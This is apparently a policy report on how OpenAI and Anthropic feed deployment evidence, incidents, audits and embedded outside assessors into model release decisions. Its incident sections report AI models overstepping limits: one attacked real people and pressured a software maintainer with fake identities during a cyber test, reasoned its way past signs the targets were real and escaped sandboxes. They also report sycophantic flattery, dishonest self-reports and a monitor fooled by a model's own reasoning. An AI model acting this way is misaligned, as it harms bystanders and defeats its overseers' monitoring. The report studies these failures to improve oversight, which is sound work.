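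The record also supports the sceptics. The only time a board at a leading developer used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, it had to reinstate him within days. Since then, the companies have added committees, rights and share classes, but no outsider has seen any of these stop a release that management wanted. Aprill complains that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies have to disclose so little.

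OpenAI's SSC is currently better able to stop a particular model, since it can halt a release without replacing anyone. Anthropic's trust has more control over who sits on the board, which matters more over several years than in the week before a launch. If the trustees disagreed with a release, they would first have to persuade or replace their directors, and by then customers might already be using the model.

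## How evidence from use returns to research and release decisions

Executives and directors judge a new model mainly by its test results, and tests cover only what someone thought to look for. Once millions of people have the model, they use it in ways that nobody tested. The developer benefits from evidence of this use only if it reaches the people who train the next model and those who decide whether to release it.

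### From a warning to a new test

Evidence from use returns to research and release decisions in five steps. A sign of trouble appears, someone judges how serious it is, investigators look for the cause, and the company fixes the fault. The company then changes a test or a release rule so that the same fault would block a future model's release. This last step is the easiest to skip because the emergency is over by then.

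| Step | Evidence the company uses | How the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, press stories, studies of conversations | Nobody is watching the activity, or the people affected like what the model is doing |
| Severity | Number of people affected, worst likely outcome, earlier cases | Staff handle warnings one at a time and miss the pattern |
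| Cause | Logs, training records, the model's written reasoning, reruns with one detail changed | Several harmless-looking changes combine, or the model's own explanation is misleading |
| Fix | Account bans, new instructions, misuse filters, retraining, a return to the old version | The fix blocks one route and leaves the fault in the model |
| New test or rule | Examples from the incident | Training improves the score on the new test without curing the fault, or the score has no power to block a release |

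OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework summarises the company's incident response plan, which covers the first four steps fairly well. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. A response team then works out the cause and scope, contains the damage and looks for a longer-term solution. The company separately checks whether it has a legal duty to report the incident.

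The fifth step is weaker. OpenAI "may" hold a retrospective "if needed" to record lessons and deal with unfinished work. Its risk assessments can draw on monitoring and past investigations, so the lessons can reach the people who decide on releases. But the published summary doesn't require OpenAI to create a new test after an incident.

### Misuse reports and complaints

Developers usually detect misuse sooner than other problems, because software can search for it. Classifiers flag suspicious requests, investigators look at the accounts behind them, and the company closes accounts that break its rules. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

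OpenAI publishes similar accounts. The October 2026 posts on its *Safety* page include one on "false front" operations and a community safety report that announced new protections for teenagers. The false fronts belonged to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

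Threat reports like these cover only the misuse that the company caught and chose to publish, so a rise in cases could mean more misuse or better detection. The usual response is to ban accounts and improve filters. That is often enough when the problem is a particular group of users, but it does little to fix a fault that affects all users.

Complaints from ordinary users can reveal a fault in a model if the fault annoys them. Users complain when a model refuses a reasonable request or gets a fact wrong, but they have much less reason to complain when it agrees with them too readily.

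### Studies of conversations

A developer could read its users' conversations to find problems that nobody reports, but this would badly invade their privacy. Anthropic introduced a partial solution, Clio, in December 2024. A Claude model summarises each conversation without personal details, and software groups similar summaries together. Claude then describes each group, and Clio discards groups that come from too few people. Analysts can see that many users are asking about a subject, but not who those users are.

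In its first large study using Clio, Anthropic analysed a million conversations and found that software development was the most common use. Clio also showed that the company's safety classifiers had flagged harmless conversations, such as job seekers asking for help with their CVs. Its main drawback is that the minimum group size used to protect privacy can also hide rare harms, including some of the worst.

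The Anthropic Economic Index applies the same method to work. Its first edition, in February 2025, matched conversations to the tasks that make up American occupations. In about 36% of occupations, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. By September, the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39%. These figures are useful evidence of how work is changing, but they can't establish whether anyone lost a job or stopped learning a skill.

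OpenAI has studied wellbeing more directly. In March 2025 it published research with the MIT Media Lab that combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions with a four-week trial of almost 1,000 people. Heavier users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. However, the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

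In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and that the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, each share comes to about 1.2 million people, so a small change in the model's behaviour could affect a large number of people. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people turn to it because they are already unwell.

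### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI made such a change by accident in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

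OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

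Before the launch, results from automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Results also looked good in an *A/B test*, in which OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Poor results on the safety tests could block a launch, but those tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress.

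Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some felt it was slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance and related problems, but the company hadn't yet made their work part of the release process.

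OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few experts' unease. It released the update because users who had tried it liked it, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". The A/B test was particularly misleading because OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval and then judged it by that approval.

The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This was quick, but ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people.

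Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec had a section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test that could delay a model's release for violating it.

OpenAI then promised several changes to its launch process:

- It would formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them exactly and the A/B results were good.
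- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to the judgement of staff who had used the model.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before the general launch.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first of these matters most, because it allows an expert's concerns to outweigh a good score. But OpenAI didn't say who must approve a model's behaviour, or how serious the concerns must be to stop a launch. Under commercial pressure, the same managers could again decide to launch on the same mixed evidence.

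### Whether the new launch rules were enough

Since then, OpenAI has stopped at least one model because of its behaviour. In 2025 it used deception tests mainly to track progress, but in September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model reported its own actions less honestly than its predecessor did. The decision is consistent with the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, but it isn't known whether the promise led to it.

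The record on users' wellbeing is less encouraging. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged his dependence on it and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety testing before its 2024 launch. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, over suicides and delusions. These are allegations, and OpenAI has denied liability in the Raine case.

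Whatever the courts decide, the complaint from Adam Raine's parents concerns the kind of model that OpenAI went back to, because he died on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update. Undoing the update removed a sudden change for the worse, but it couldn't fix any fault already in the older version. Comparing each new model with the last one would also miss such a fault.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken during long conversations. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot is likely to have long conversations with it, but these are much harder to test than a single question and answer. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. This was an improvement, but it came almost six months after the company admitted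 that it had left its research on emotional reliance out of the release process.

Users sometimes pushed in the opposite direction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a companion, and within days the company gave paying users access to the old model again. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. People who depend on a product will object to losing it, so a company that measures success by user satisfaction will find it hard to act on evidence of dependence.

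The launch rules that OpenAI announced in May 2025 were therefore worthwhile but not enough. They made staff more likely to catch another sudden change in personality, but the slower problem needed different tests, which OpenAI added only after people had come to serious harm.

### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

Evidence can also come from an outside tester. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most the models could do.

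According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations across ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

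AISI noticed the behaviour three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but AISI had no monitoring designed for the exercise itself. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and other recent incidents, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had resumed most of its work by 1 October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests.

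Anthropic was already investigating four incidents of its own, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. After a fourth turned up in transcripts that this search had missed, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, chosen more broadly, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic found nothing else as severe.

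Anthropic also revised its view of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. It then reran parts of the transcripts with clearer evidence that the targets were real, and Mythos 5 mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and regretted relying so heavily on the model's own account. One of its monitoring systems would have made the same mistake, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

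The October follow-up to AISI's test supported the same conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's researchers replayed the incident in a simulation, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model, when asked, increasingly acknowledged that an attack would harm someone, but continued to attack in every run. When given a note telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

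Mythos 5 could correctly say what it would be wrong to do and then do it anyway, which makes release tests harder to design. Questioning a model is quick and easy, but testers need to watch it work on long, difficult tasks, which takes far more resources and, as AISI found, can be dangerous.

### How later models behaved

Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audit had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests based on the incidents, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. In one of these tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

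The newer Claude models did better still in AISI's own set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic thinks changes to its training explain at least some of the improvement, and has found that more alignment training reduces this kind of biased reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that the newer models are better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, and later Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI, but Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't tell which explanation is right.

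The same uncertainty applies to Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists parts of the model's system card that closely resemble the summer's incidents. These parts cover impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and the publication of harmful software packages. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's sandbox test, the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a British government test, a pre-release version suspected in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

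OpenAI's experience shows the risk of relying on tests that a company builds from its own incidents. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test based on the tasks behind the Hugging Face break-in. But it did worse in AISI's scenarios, where it attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for Sol. Astra wrote in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real exercise. Even so, its good score on OpenAI's test did not carry over to a similar one. AISI tested Astra before its release but did not publish *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) until 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra went on sale.

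At Anthropic, the incidents changed the written risk assessment more than the release decisions. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and cited the incidents as the reason. Anthropic released the model anyway. It kept the estimate at "low" for Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the same rating for Mythos 5.2. The rating may well be right, since all the incidents happened without the safeguards that customers get. But nobody outside the company can tell how much worse the incidents would have had to be to stop a release.

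Anthropic also reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI evaluated the model later, and its testing was part of the system card for Mythos 5.2. An outside tester's findings can't influence a release if the tester gets the model afterwards, and at this point the developer still decided when outside testers got access.

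### Harms that build up slowly

The faults described so far were fairly easy to act on once someone had noticed them. A company can rerun a test, count attacks and compare two models within days. Effects on jobs, learning and dependence are harder to act on because they build up over months and have many causes. A student may learn less because of a chatbot, a bad school or both, and may use several companies' models in the same year.

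Developers also release new models faster than researchers can gather this evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, several models would come out during a study that followed students through one school year, and OpenAI could reasonably reply that the model studied was out of date.

No developer is publicly known to have delayed, changed or withdrawn a model because of findings about jobs or learning. Anthropic's Economic Index has informed public debate, but the company hasn't identified any result in it that would stop a release. Companies have responded with optional features instead. OpenAI, for example, introduced a study mode in July 2025 that guides students towards an answer, and soon afterwards began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. These features may help, but a student who just wants the answer can turn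 study mode off.

Emotional dependence is a partial exception, because OpenAI now tests new models for it before release. Anthropic also reports results on mental health and users' wellbeing when it releases a model, as in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. These tests measure how a model responds to someone who seems vulnerable or too attached to it, but they can't measure what happens to that person after six months. Neither company has publicly named a score at which it would refuse to release a model.

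A release gate may be the wrong tool for dealing with job losses. One company's decision to hold back a model would make little difference if its competitors were selling similar ones, and some of the people who lost work might have lost it anyway. Taxes, training and employment law seem better suited. By contrast, a company's design choices partly determine how dependent users become on its model and how much they learn. A developer could give a new model to some users several months before others, with their consent, and compare how the two groups fare. It could also commit in advance to changing the next model if the results were bad.

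### When the weights are public

All of this monitoring depends on the model running on the developer's servers. Even then the developer doesn't see everything, because some business customers arrange for it not to keep their data. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer sees none of those conversations. It can't count misuse, ban an account, run an A/B test or study how use changes over time. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the version that causes harm may differ from the one the developer tested.

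A company that publishes a model's weights has to rely on outside researchers, victims, the press and any hosting firms willing to share what they see to learn how the model is used. It also can't recall a faulty version, as Roetzer pointed out in a Marketing AI Institute article after the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could withdraw that update within days because every copy ran on servers it controlled. If it had published the weights, people who enjoyed the update's flattery could have kept using the model for as long as they liked.

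## Internal audit, staff reporting and embedded assessors

Most of the rules described so far rely on the people bound by them to report whether they complied. Examples include OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts and the risk assessments behind Anthropic's approvals. To find out whether staff follow the rules, somebody has to check the company's records against them. A developer can give that job to its own auditors, hire outside reviewers, or let outside evaluators work inside the company. Employees can also report what they see.

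### How internal audit would work

Internal audit dates back to the 1930s and is standard at listed companies, banks and public bodies. Gomez and colleagues worked out how it could operate at an AI developer. The chief audit executive, who leads the audit team, reports directly to the board. The executive proposes what to examine over the coming months, based on the company's biggest risks, and the board approves the plan. In principle, the auditors can see anything inside the company. The EU Code requires the results of such checks to reach the board, but lets companies choose whether to use an internal team.

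Audits can examine the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. A model-level audit checks, for instance, whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do. A system-level audit looks at how access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in practice. A governance-level audit covers release gates, how warnings reach senior staff, and the use of any power to override a decision. Gomez and colleagues think model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but these audits also cost the most, go out of date fastest and are most likely to delay a release. Governance-level audits cost less, and they stay valid for longer because decision rights change less often than models.

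At OpenAI, a governance-level auditor could check that the Safety Advisory Group had both of its reports before leadership decided on each major release in a year. A system-level auditor could sample serious alerts and measure how long work took to stop after each one. Neither check requires much knowledge of machine learning. But a company with poor safety tests could pass both, since the auditors would have confirmed only that the reports existed and that staff reacted quickly. This is a good reason to combine the levels, as Gomez and colleagues suggest, even though it costs more.

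Staffing involves a compromise between independence and secrecy. In-house auditors know the company and reduce the risk of leaks, but they depend on the company for their salaries. An outside firm is more independent, but the company has to trust it with very sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. The company can then show the most sensitive material to only a few people, for a limited time or in a secure room.

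The usual yearly audits would also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between audits. They recommend checking different things at different intervals, with quick reviews or continuous automated checks where conditions change fast.

Even a well-designed audit function needs scarce technical experts, can slow launches, and may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. Its reports go to the board, so they help only if directors act on them, and the public may never see them.

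Gomez and colleagues don't name any AI developer with such a function, and it isn't clear whether the big technology companies' internal auditors check compliance with a safety framework.

### Compliance reviews and the lapses Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has a partial substitute. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promises internal compliance reviews and, roughly once a year, an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The outside reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic assessed a model on time and sent the assessment to the right people without asking whether the assessment's conclusion was correct.

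The most detailed public results of this kind of checking come from October 2024, when Anthropic looked back on the policy's first year and listed four lapses. One was the use of weak testing techniques described earlier. The others were:

- Staff finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the provisional tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
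- In one area of risk, they had not designed the tests to establish the policy's "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth in a model's training.

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than a minimal risk. That judgment is easy to accept for the three-day delay, which the company says allowed for better tests. The missing buffer seems more serious, because its purpose was to give warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic said that its methods could not yet predict such a margin with confidence and that models' abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time.

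Anthropic fixed some of the lapses by changing the rule. For example, it extended the testing interval from three months to six and clarified the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks. It also promised to track compliance better. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing a three-day delay that outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed. But it found the lapses itself, judged their seriousness and decided what to publish, so the list is weak evidence that there were no others.

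Later entries on the same page, up to May 2026, contain no similar list, but Anthropic may now disclose any further lapses in its Risk Reports instead.

### Staff reporting channels

Employees can notice a lapse months before an auditor arrives. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy, introduced internally the month before, on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Being able to ask informally should help, because many people who see something odd aren't sure it breaks a rule and may not want to make a formal accusation.

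OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* encourages employees to speak up about anything that may break the law or company policy, or create a serious health or safety risk. It has a separate procedure for AI safety concerns, a section on reporting to outsiders, and a ban on retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive of its kind among frontier AI companies. AIWI, which campaigns for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, had given OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 version, so it is partly praising changes it had asked for.

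A reporting policy is of little use if employees have signed away their right to criticise the company. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they disparaged the company. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and to let people disclose that they had signed one.

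These promises cover criticism, but companies can still require staff to keep information confidential, and safety warnings often contain confidential information. The law protects some disclosures, but an employee may have to decide what to share before knowing whether the company will treat it as a report or a leak.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the end of September 2026 over a dispute about confidential information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR for an independent audit of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

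OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. CBS News reported that, after they published their letter on 8 October, the company repeated that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

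Korbak disagrees about METR, saying that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." According to Wang, OpenAI justified her dismissal by citing her use of an executive's email account. She wrote that the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that nobody removed it when she later asked the IT department to do so. In their letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to The Information, a technology news site.

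Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified without seeing the evidence. OpenAI may have found real violations that it can't describe without harming someone's privacy or revealing more confidential material. But the lack of detail does harm even if the dismissals were justified, because colleagues can't tell what they must avoid. Employees who work with an outside auditor have to share sensitive information, and they may reasonably share less of it for fear of dismissal. OpenAI could reduce this fear by writing down what such employees may disclose and having someone outside their chain of command review any proposed dismissal.

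The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, and six weeks later it announced that METR and three other organisations would become *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside a developer and have access to its internal systems and staff.

### Why evaluators moved inside

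Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside tests, done shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, and no test of a model can reveal that.

In September 2026 the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Jacob Charnock and seven co-authors, in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommended that developers start embedded assessments immediately. They said the assessments should cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls that limit them, and model alignment. They also recommended that the work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear process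 for escalating disputes.

Anthropic announced its arrangement in October. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It can require METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

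The four assessors at OpenAI have narrower tasks. Apollo is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will look at whether training rewards this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any the company's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

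The table compares the five arrangements, using the assessors' own announcements and the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Duration | Access | Contact with staff | Payment | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | None for its first assessment there, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic has no veto and can redact only set categories; METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
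| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, with six people | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; OpenAI must hear about others first | Not known | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Not known | Versions of the model from the selected training run, with records of its behaviour and of alerts | Not known | Not known | Publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
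| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | Not known | None; OpenAI pays for computing and equipment | OpenAI can request redactions; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not known | Internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not known | Publishes some findings as the work goes on; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |

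Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives the company's board more information than it gives the public. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, including those on internal models. Transluce can also take disagreements over access or redactions directly to the committee. This could make the committee less dependent on management for information, although Transluce can report only on the tests it was allowed to review.

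### Objections to OpenAI's programme

Critics complained that OpenAI's programme fell well short of what chief executive Sam Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees "tell you what you're missing". Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

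OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. They can also ask the company for formal statements about things they learned informally.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. This rule protects OpenAI against mistakes and rumours, but it also gives the company some control over which staff warnings reach the public. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

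OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify when assessors find that a model deceives its users, who could protect themselves if they knew.

Goodfire is the least like an auditor, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the help. Overall, he was glad that OpenAI had invited credible organisations to do useful research, but saw the programme as a step back from Altman's promise. That seems fair, since assessors who spend six weeks with a handful of models can find a weak test but can't tell whether staff generally follow the rules.

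### What METR found at Anthropic

The fullest published result so far comes from METR's study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

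METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

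METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite these uncertainties, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, whereas research also involves choosing which questions to pursue.

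The estimate is relevant to Anthropic's own rules because one test for its AI research threshold is whether progress has doubled in speed. METR's figure is close to double, though it uses a different period for comparison. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could reach a different view partly because it had seen a private version of the Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data.

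METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. As a result, readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just information in the much narrower set of categories it announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

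In September, before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) had answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objected that METR had too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The last objection is the strongest, because METR can't stop a release and Anthropic can end its access, which a bank can't do to its examiners. METR's disagreement about the threshold is some evidence, though, that it will contradict Anthropic in public.

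Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that an auditor can check whether a company tested a model on time, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, and Cotra worries that safety standards can't develop if the evidence behind that judgement stays secret. For example, other researchers who doubt the 80% figure in METR's assessment can't examine much of what led to it.

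METR's review also appeared late, on 5 November. That was sixteen weeks after the date its finding about the threshold applies to, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. Reviews would need to arrive much sooner to influence the decisions they examine.

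## How companies change their own rules

Auditors and embedded assessors can only check a company against the rules it has at the time, and the company can change those rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can object but can't block them. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to publish each new version of the policy before it took effect. It now only has to publish by the day the change takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

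At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides whether to adopt them, much as it decides on releases. Executives at both companies can therefore propose weakening a rule that might delay their plans. At OpenAI they can also approve the change, subject to the board's oversight.

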